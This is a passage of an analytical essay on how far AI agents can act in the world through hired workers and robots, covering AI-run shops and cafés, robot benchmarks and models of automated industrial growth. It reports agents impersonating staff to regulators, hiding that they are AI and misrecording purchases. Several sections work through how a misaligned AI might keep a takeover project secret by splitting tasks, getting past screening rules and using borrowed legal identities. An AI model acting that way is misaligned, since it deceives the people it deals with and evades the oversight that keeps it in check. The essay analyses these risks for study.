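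Bhatt also explains why adding people may not add knowledge. A content moderator who receives too many requests may approve everything without looking, leaving the agent confident in a wrong answer. People who know an AI is monitoring them may report what they think it rewards. A person can hear a dripping tap but needs laboratory equipment to measure the amount of a protein in a blood sample.

Much of the burden falls on people who never agreed to help. One user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. Bhatt also imagines an agent whose user is in a meeting when it needs his Social Security number, so it phones his mother because she usually answers. Bhatt mainly worries that people will end up "less in the loop and more on call", reporting facts while the agent makes the decisions. He proposes having agents log every request they make to a person and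 limiting the number of requests per hour. Such a limit would reduce an agent's access to the world without making it less intelligent.

### An AI that employs people

The most informative trials of AI as an employer come from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents by giving them real money and tools. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company gave Luna $100,000, a payment card, internet access and instructions to make a profit.

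Luna chose the stock, set the prices and designed a logo. It found decorators on Yelp, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, which summarises Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also interviewed job candidates, and did not always mention that it was an AI. One candidate apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face and said the camera was off. Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

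Luna hired two assistants because it could not unlock the door, fill the shelves or deal with thieves. They earn $22 to $24 an hour, according to *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), an article on the Polish site Spider's Web. Luna ordered far too many candles, and mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. The shop lost about $13,000, according to an early account, and by August it had still not made a profit.

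The company's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April with a budget of just over $21,000. Its AI manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired baristas. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Much of the spending was on setup.

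Mona ordered supplies poorly. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas pointed out the problem with the eggs, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. On some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Only a few of these mistakes resulted from having no body. Anyone in the kitchen could see that there was no stove, and the baristas could easily tell Mona. Most of the other problems involved memory. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that Mona forgets old orders once they fall outside its context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. AFP's *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Mona also forgot a barista's holiday requests, messaged him at night and regularly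 asked him to pay for purchases himself.

Luna's memory failed in a similar way. One of its assistants was late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

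Better memory would have prevented most of these errors, so they are weak evidence about the limits of a more capable AI. The founders' legal and financial backing is harder to replace. Andon Labs signed the leases and is the legal employer of the shop's staff. It guarantees their pay, and its employees sort out the money when Luna cancels a shift. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, the store's lead assistant said that Andon Labs and Anthropic would cover the rent and running costs for three years. Without that support, a shopkeeper with these results would have had to worry about closing.

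*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on the shop's website, states that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when it lacks a tool or an ability. This seems accurate. The agent does most of the management, the assistants do the physical work, and the founders provide the money and legal standing and can step in.

Lukas Petersson expects AI to reduce the need for people faster in some businesses than in others. He says in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that AI can already run a vending machine business, and guesses that it will take two years to be able to run a company like Walmart and five for health care. He attributes the differences to regulation and physical unpredictability, and says that agents do better in simpler operations.

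### Whether instructions can replace skill

Most adults can learn to serve coffee or stock shelves in a few days, but an AI with more ambitious goals might need people to do skilled work. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a superintelligence might require only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. That would be a modest requirement if the AI could turn anyone into a competent technician by telling them what to do.

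*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, which attempted the same biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use leading AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results.

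The AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks, which was 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it. The models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, so these tests were a poor guide to how much the models would help a beginner in the lab.

The trial does not rule out a useful benefit. So few people in either group finished that even a doubling of the success rate would have been hard to detect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

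AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and there are better ways to use them than having a novice type questions. An AI watching through a camera and speaking through an earpiece could point out mistakes as they happened, including ones the novice would not have thought to ask about. It might be a very good teacher, but the novice would still need practice to gain tacit knowledge, which can take years in some industries, such as chip-making.

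The AI could avoid the problem by hiring someone who already has the skill. The Debrief, citing *Nature*, reports that a few scientists have offered specialised services on RentAHuman. This costs more, and it could make it harder for the AI to hide what the work is for, because a technician skilled enough to work without instructions is also much more likely than a novice to recognise a dangerous experiment.

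### Refusal, suspicion and split tasks

Luna and Mona did not need to act in secret. An AI acting against people's wishes would risk its helpers refusing, becoming suspicious or telling someone.

Workers' refusal is not a very reliable safeguard. Mehta and Deshkumar found a RentAHuman listing that offered $60 an hour for impersonating another person in job interviews and daily meetings. A related listing received 72 applications. Another 79 people applied to help with the one-time codes that protect online accounts. Applying is not the same as committing a crime, and some of these people may hardly have read the listing, but a requester needs only one applicant who is willing.

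Workers may not know they are dealing with an AI either. The insurance staff who hung up on Meta's agent had recognised it, but in February RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human. Even workers who know their employer is an AI may not object to that. Mona's baristas knew, and their complaints were about the night-time messages.

Krook compares an AI that hires people for a crime to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what they need to know. If the AI splits a project into small enough jobs, each one may look innocent. For example, one worker might buy a part, another might collect it and a third might take a photograph. Krook also points out that in the films the original plan almost always fails.

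A simple calculation shows when splitting would help. Suppose there are *n* helpers, and each has an independent chance *q* of becoming suspicious and alerting someone who stops the project. Then

chance that nobody raises the alarm = (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If an AI's project uses 20 helpers and each has a 5% chance of raising the alarm, the project has a 36% chance of staying secret. If the AI splits every job into five, it needs 100 helpers. Even if each of them is only a fifth as likely to raise the alarm, the chance of secrecy is still 37%. Splitting jobs helps much only if it reduces each helper's chance of raising the alarm by a larger factor than it increases the number of helpers.

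Splitting a task among several people would probably hide its purpose for some errands, since a person delivering a cold Pepsi learns little from the job. But someone has to put the pieces together, and that person sees more than the others. Splitting a task into more pieces also creates more jobs to describe and check, and a mistake in one can hold up the rest.

A platform, a bank or the company running the AI might also notice, since each can see many of the pieces at once. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, based on features such as keywords and price, and applied them to the February listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, and only one was a false alarm. Careful wording would defeat rules this crude. An AI could also spread its jobs over several platforms, but it would then have to maintain an identity and a source of money on each one.

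Legal identity is a real obstacle for an AI. The law treats AI as software or property, so it cannot be an employer or sign a lease in its own name. The AI agent Mona was able to apply for outdoor seating partly because the form did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for banking and official business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. A willing person or company can provide a legal identity for as long as the AI needs one, but this leaves a name on the documents, and the police can question the person it belongs to.

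The law also affects how many questions workers ask. A worker who unknowingly takes part in a crime generally lacks the intent needed for guilt. Krook suggests making workers and users liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they meant no harm. Workers would then have a reason to find out what a strange job was for, and to turn it down.

An AI would have much less need for deception if its helpers shared its aims. They could use their own judgement, lend their names and work without pay. Some might need little persuasion. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to kill the Queen of England. The chatbot called this "very wise" and told him he could do it. In 2021 police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he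 acted.

Chail was mentally ill and already had the plan when the chatbot encouraged it, so the case does not show that an AI could recruit ordinary people to a cause of its own. But human movements and criminal groups find committed members, and a more persuasive AI in contact with millions of people might too. Such allies could help the AI take over, but they would also know enough to expose it.

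People can also deceive an AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. Strangers can similarly deceive an AI that relies on them for information, and a helper who stops believing in the project can send it false reports.

Large projects would also require a lot of supervision. Andon Labs let about 25 journalists at *Fortune* send requests to an agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. Handling dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had never made. Lichtenberg reports that it then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived barely in time. A more capable system could run a separate copy of itself to supervise each worker around the clock, which no human employer could afford to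 do. The copies would still have to share accurate records, and the workers could still talk to one another.

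## What AI can do with robots and what holds robots back

An AI system with enough capable robots could avoid most of the trouble of hiring people, who may ask what a job is for or call the police. Developers can build robots to refuse some orders. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind wrote hundreds of dangerous orders disguised as harmless ones. DeepMind says the language model supervising its newest robots resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for an earlier model. Such refusals protect people from outsiders who give the robots orders, but offer much less protection from the supervising model itself.

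A bigger obstacle is how little most robots can do. Laboratory robots stay in one place and do a narrow range of tasks. The large majority of industrial robots follow scripts or are controlled by a person, according to the research group Epoch AI. Replacing a cable in a crawl space requires a robot that can work in places and handle objects that nobody has prepared for it.

### How a model moves a robot

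A robot's cameras record its surroundings, and sensors measure the angle of each joint. Software has to turn this data and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" into commands for dozens of motors. It has to do this again a fraction of a second later, because the robot has moved and its surroundings may have changed.

Most systems divide the work between layers that run at different speeds. The top layer is a reasoning model that breaks the instruction into steps and tracks them. Google's SayCan system used a language model this way in 2022. To clean up a spill, the model determined that the robot should get a rag and go to the spill, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The middle layer is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in the camera images and the current step and produces arm and hand movements. The bottom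 layer is a fast controller that turns those movements into motor commands and keeps the robot upright.

The bottom layer has to be fast because a tipping robot's errors grow quickly unless corrected early. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimated that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands per second, or one every 12 milliseconds. The language models they tested could produce one only every 2.5 to 5 seconds, by which time the robot would have fallen.

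They therefore paused the simulation while each model thought, and tried several ways of connecting it to a robot. Models did badly when they had to work out every movement themselves. None got a humanoid up off the floor, and the best finished only 5.5% of its kitchen tasks with a fixed robot arm. Some did better when they wrote a program that reacted for them, and several kept a four-legged robot balanced this way for nearly two seconds. With a ready-made walking controller, a model only had to send commands such as "forward" or "turn", and the strongest models could find their way around simple courses. A good controller lets a model do more in the physical world without making it more intelligent.

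Newer models depend less on this help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions a gripper should move through. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, and after five attempts the results were very good. But Understanding Robots notes that Astra stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. These pauses don't matter when painting a canvas, but they are a problem when an object is moving, such as a sliding plate. Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a backup in case the internet connection failed.

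Smaller models are quicker. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 can judge when to stop pouring a cup of coffee. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* puts its average timing error on such tasks at just under a second, which is tolerable for pouring coffee but too large for catching an egg.

### Demonstration, simulation and trial

Engineers train robot software in two main ways. One is *learning from demonstration*, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot through a task and a neural network learns to imitate the movements. The start-up Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a sock inside out with 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). This method suits floppy things like socks and towels, which are hard to describe with equations. But the robot learns only what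 the operator could do through the controls, and most of the effort goes into a single task.

In *reinforcement learning*, software tries movements, receives a score for each attempt, and does more of whatever scored well. Nobody has to show it the right movement, but it needs a huge number of attempts, and a real robot makes them slowly and breaks things. Engineers therefore run most of the attempts in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a controller from Nvidia and its collaborators that handles many kinds of whole-body movement and worked on a real robot without further training.

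Simulation prepares robots much better for dancing than for housework. When a robot dances, "the floor doesn't do anything", the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI. But a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all behave differently when gripped, and a robot learns the wrong movements if its simulator models them incorrectly. *Humanoid robots are coming*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Nvidia's director of robotics, Jim Fan, compares robots trained in simulation to a blindfolded gymnast, who performs a rehearsed routine beautifully until a kerb or a small child gets in the way.

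Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it announced on 10 November 2026, partly on thousands of simulated trials that a language model generated from a single filmed scene. The developers added real demonstrations and 5,000 hours of touch data from a Chinese collection, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

### Recent results

Success rates in recent tests run from 96% to zero, depending on the task and on how much preparation went into it.

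| Task | Robot and conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting metal brackets into trays | Real humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines, after weeks of extra training | 96% |
| Ten household and industrial tasks | Simulated humanoid, five practice runs per task | 61 of 100 attempts |
| Ten everyday tasks, such as turning a sock inside out | Real robot, many demonstrations of each task | 52% |
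| The hardest tasks in the RoboDojo-RC benchmark | Real robots controlled by a general language model | About 10% |
| 16 complete jobs, such as preparing a drink | Simulated robot with two arms | 0 |

The Mercedes-Benz result comes from a pilot of Gemini Robotics 2.5 at plants in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took loose brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. This was real factory work, but the task was narrow and the developers had trained for it. If a robot placed one part every 30 seconds and failed with one in 25, somebody would have to step in about every 12 minutes, unless the robot could fix its own mistakes, as Google DeepMind says Apollo sometimes did.

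Performance varies a lot even between similar tasks. The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Google DeepMind says the new version's success rates are 30 to 100% higher, depending on the task. Even the largest of those gains would raise the success rate for screwing in a bulb to only 72%.

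Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine general-purpose models on a virtual copy of the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, carrying over only the notes and code it had written. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every attempt at the tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. Claude Fable 5.2 came second, with 43 successes to Astra's 61. But no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine, and the nine models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

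Much of the difficulty was in gripping things. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once.

On real robots, the best general model needs about 30 minutes and $115 of computing for each of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks it completes, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground also combines many benchmarks into an index. On that index, the leading system's odds of outscoring a 2024 reference model doubled about every five months for two years, and since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace continued for a year, the top system would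 complete nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks. But this projection relies on less than three months of data, and much of the recent gain came from two models within eight days.

Rankings like these also depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo's simulated tests because it did very well on puzzles, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. Specialised robot models were better at precise movements, as Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains.

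Whole jobs are much harder than single steps. Robots' Last Exam, which published its first results on 28 November 2026, simulates work in cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate steps when the scene was set up for each one. At that rate, a five-step job would succeed about 6% of the time if the robot couldn't retry. None of the nine models completed any of the 16 full jobs with a robot body.

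Independent tests in ordinary homes and workplaces are scarce, because someone has to pay for a fleet of robots and put everything back after each attempt. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a planned project that would offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots in 140 environments and publish the failures as well as the successes. Robots can fail unexpectedly in new places. One from Fauna Robotics could walk on almost every surface but tripped on one very rough carpet.

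### Whether the brain or the body is the limit

Cotra leans towards thinking that poor software holds humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do. Robots controlled by people provide some of the best evidence for this. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party in October 2024. Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software wasn't, so Tesla apparently hired people to control the robots remotely. If a person can do a job through a robot's cameras and motors, the robot's body is good enough for software to do it too.

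A remote operator's failure proves much less, because the problem may be the controls, which usually don't let the operator feel what the robot's fingers are touching. Software connected directly to good sensors might succeed with the same hands.

Other tests also suggest that software holds robots back. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when they only had to describe in text what they would do. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in real homes.

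Robots' Last Exam offers evidence that both the AI and the robot's body hold robots back. In an easier version of the test, the models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera, with no arms or joints to limit them. The best model still completed only five of the 16 jobs, so most of the failures had nothing to do with the body. But the models failed those five jobs too when they had to use a realistic robot body.

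Sometimes the limit is the software that connects the AI to the robot. Robocurve, a robotics testing group, had the AI model Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. New control software then let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. With the same model and arms, it succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of four minutes, and the average computing cost fell from $164 to $13. OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped create the new tools, so AI can help remove some of these limits.

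Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the body matters more than most developers admit. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial interest, but he also has long experience selling robots to factories. He points out that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, much as in the 1960s, and that suction cups are the other standard choice. He says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

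Brooks also doubts that training can solve the problem without data on touch. Speech recognition systems learned from huge numbers of recordings, but telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Touch has no comparable history of research. Tesla and the start-up Figure were training humanoids on videos of people working, but video doesn't record how hard a finger presses. If dexterity depends on information like this, more video won't supply it.

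Brooks supported his case with roboticist Benjie Holson's list of 15 tasks, such as peeling an orange, which he thought any eight-year-old could do. Three and a half months after the list came out, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of the tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but that the robots did both using only cameras. A camera can detect some forces indirectly, since a jammed key stops moving and soft bread bends under a knife.

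Brooks therefore seems to have underestimated what robots can do without touch. But Physical Intelligence's robots failed almost half the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person, so touch might still help a lot. In January 2026, Holson published a harder list of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

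Robot hands have improved since Brooks wrote. Hindustan Times reports that the best ones now match or surpass human hands in dexterity, but Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says they are still much less sensitive. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, has strong commercial reasons to be optimistic about the company's Optimus robot, but he called designing its hand and forearm "an incredibly difficult engineering challenge", according to Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* (2026).

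However, robots may not need to copy the human hand. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, mentions the argument that infrared and other sensors could make up for a poor sense of touch, as laser and radar sensors help self-driving cars whose cameras are worse than human eyes. Lee adds that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Something similar has happened in shipping, where soft packaging and suction grippers developed together. An AI planning its own factory could design all of it to suit its robots' hands.

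### The shortage of training data

Robots also have far less data to learn from than chatbots do. In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, popularised an estimate of this gap. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train chatbots, and robots would probably need even more data, according to Supercar Blondie's *Optimus might not be prime*. Goldberg did not expect truly skilled humanoid robots within ten years.

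The estimate is less discouraging with a large fleet. If 10,000 robots recorded everything they did around the clock, they would collect 100,000 years of experience in ten years, and a million robots would do it in about five weeks. But few customers will buy robots that aren't useful yet. According to Mindplex's *the challenges in advancing humanoid robots*, Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for some jobs, so that they can collect data while they work, as self-driving cars do.

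Hours of data can also be a misleading measure, because the thousandth hour of the same chore adds little. The San Francisco start-up Asimov gives customers a free three-hour house cleaning so it can record the cleaner's movements. It charges for later visits to the same home, presumably because those recordings contain less new information.

Developers hope to avoid much of the shortage with simulation and video of people. But simulators often get friction and contact wrong, and *world models*, which learn to generate realistic scenes from real recordings, do poorly in situations unlike those recordings. Turning a flat video into exact three-dimensional movements is "generally very hard", Goldberg said in an interview quoted in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*.

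Goldberg's comparison also assumes that robots will need to learn as inefficiently as chatbots did. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data, mostly through the eyes, as the largest language models. People often cite this to show how much data robots lack. But the child collected that data in only four years, so 100,000 years of experience can't be necessary for every kind of learner. Children do, however, start with brains and bodies that evolution has prepared for the task.

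Robots seem to need less data than before to learn each new task. In August 2026 two start-ups, Generalist and Skild AI, said their latest models could learn a task from a single demonstration. A model's experience with one robot also helps it control others. Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new robot in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

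The success of general language models is a more serious problem for the estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now lead Playground's index, ahead of every model built specifically for robots, though they were presumably trained mostly on text, images and code. Playground suspects that their developers gave them extra training on robots, because both are better at controlling robots than their programming ability would predict. Astra's odds of beating a rival are roughly nine times what that ability would predict. If Playground is right, some robot data is still necessary, but a model with broad knowledge of the world may need much less of it.

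### Batteries, heat and wear

Battery life limits robots, and better software does little to fix that. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while human shifts last eight to 12, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. Swappable batteries could solve this fairly easily, and a robot that stays in one place can plug in.

Heat is another problem, at least for the Unitree G1. A year or two ago, it could carry a light box for about five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60. Unitree has improved the design, and the robot can now work for five to 15 minutes for every ten minutes of rest. That is between a third and 60% of the time, up from 8 to 14%. Unitree uses inexpensive parts, and more expensive robots may do better. Humanoids can overheat even when a person controls them. When researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system for steering a humanoid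 with the operator's own body, the robot's motors overheated after five to ten minutes.

Faults caused by wear take longer to appear. Some of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to fall over when they crouched, but worked perfectly once they stood up again. Engineers eventually found that a circuit board in the leg had been bending slightly with use, until crouching pulled a cable loose. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, and even extensive analysis of the first few might not have revealed it.

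Progress on durability is therefore also limited by how long tests take. The robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend per second, testing a wire takes about 231 days. A machine that bends it ten times as fast needs 23 days, but as with other accelerated ageing tests, engineers have to check that the wire still fails the same way it would at normal speed.

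### Robots shipped and robots at work

Cotra estimates that companies are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, but production is a poor measure of how many do useful work. Figures from the research firm Counterpoint, cited by Hindustan Times, suggest that over three-fifths of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or companies gathering training data to make later robots useful. If those proportions held for a year's output of 10,000, fewer than 4,000 would go to other uses, and some of those would still be in trials.

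Humanoid prices are falling quickly. In the mid-2000s, one of Righetti's first humanoids cost about $1 million, and an equivalent Chinese machine now costs around $50,000. Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), though part of that drop may come from selling more of its smaller models. Historically, the purchase price has been well under half the cost of putting a robot to work, because customers also pay for installation, programming and repairs.

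Some humanoid robots do commercial work. According to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), Unitree's G1 began to enter viable commercial use only in 2026. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, a robot made by Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and needed five minutes of training for each new product. Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour to clean homes with a humanoid. Asimov charges from $10 for a human cleaner covered in sensors, a price it subsidises to get the data.

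Humanoids can rarely compete with people in these jobs yet. In early deployments they were less than half as efficient as human workers, according to research described in PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robots Are Falling Short on Efficiency*. Lee points out that a simpler robot can often do 90% of a task more cheaply while a person carries the parts to it. The number of humanoids at work is therefore low partly because other machines are a better buy.

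### From a working machine to wide use

People have predicted household robots for decades. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recount that a Wall Street analyst told *Time* in 1983 that the real market was ten years away, and that a South Korean minister predicted in 2005 that every Korean home would have a robot by 2020. Both forecasts came before robots could do household work. Self-driving cars and delivery robots are more useful comparisons because they show what happened once the machines worked.

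Driverless cars have spread more slowly than their developers predicted. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. A decade after those predictions, Google's project, now called Waymo, runs taxis in only 11 cities, though its cars crash less often than human drivers in the areas where they operate.

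Rare situations caused much of the delay. Lee says that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. If a trip includes 100 situations that could go wrong, a car that handles 99% of them correctly completes 37% of trips without a mistake, while a car that handles 99.99% completes 99%. The 99% car is good enough for an impressive demonstration but not for operating without a driver. Waymo then had to win approval from regulators, buy cars, and build depots to maintain them.

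Starship's delivery robots had a much easier job. They are boxes on wheels that carry lunches along pavements at about four miles per hour. Lee visited some at George Mason University six years before his debate with Cotra, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still uncommon. They needed no major breakthrough, so Lee doesn't know exactly why they haven't spread further. He suspects that making them reliable took more engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunches wasn't very profitable.

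Two examples aren't enough to establish how long humanoid robots will take to spread. Humanoids may spread faster than driverless taxis, because a humanoid that drops a plate is less dangerous than a car that runs a red light. They could spread more slowly, because household and factory work is more varied than driving. Stronger AI should shorten the software part of the delay, but it would still take time to build depots like Waymo's and fix problems like Agility's loose cables.

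Much of the delay also comes from businesses needing robots that are legal, safe around strangers and cheaper than a worker. An AI running robots on a closed site, with no need for profit, could ignore some of these requirements and use machines that were slow, dangerous to stand near and expensive to run. The machines would still break down, and the AI would need people to repair and replace them until robots could do that work.

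## How quickly machines could build more machines without people

Robots that could build and repair other robots would multiply. If *N* machines have a doubling time of *d*, then after a time *t* there will be

*N* × 2^(t/d)

machines. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, doublings. That is just over 13 years if each doubling takes a year, and just over three years if each takes three months. The size of the starting stock matters much less. With a one-year doubling time, starting with ten times as many robots would save only 3.3 years.

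Most of the growth comes at the end. If the number of robots doubled every year, 10,000 would become about 10 million after ten years, and the other 90 million needed to reach 100 million would arrive in the next three and a third years. People could watch the early stages for years without seeing much change around them.

### What has to double

To build a copy of itself, a robot needs machine tools, steel, copper, chips, electricity and a building to work in. Without outside supplies, the robots and everything used to make them can double only as fast as whichever necessary part is slowest to double.

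Robots are probably not the slowest part of the process. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in about six weeks. Today's humanoids need long rests and work more slowly than people, but a robot that worked half the time at half a person's speed would still pay for itself in under six months.

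Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the speed of the other parts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. Binder adds data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In an economy with a single product, if machines worth $100 make $70 worth of new machines a year, after replacing worn-out ones, the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year. With some 400 industries, the calculation also has to find the mix in which all of them can grow together.

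In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series from 2026, Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He then adds complications one at a time. His growth rates correspond to these doubling times:

| Assumption added | Factories run as in wartime | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
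| Robots and computing cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Ores get poorer and energy gets cleaner | 12 months | 7 months |
| Building and delivery take time | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Today's economy grows far more slowly than a fully automated one could, because extra factories are useless without extra workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make workers, almost all output could go into growth.

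The estimates change fairly little when Binder varies the inputs. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the wartime doubling time from 11 months to 18. Scarce metals make little difference, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time to about 18 months.

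The assumption that AI and robots can do every job is the hardest to defend. According to a note on an online forum introducing Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the tables show what would follow from full automation but contain no information about when it will come.

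### Delays and slow starts

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows why such delays matter more as everything else speeds up. Suppose an industry's output becomes useful only after a delay τ. If the industry would grow at a rate *a* without the delay, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

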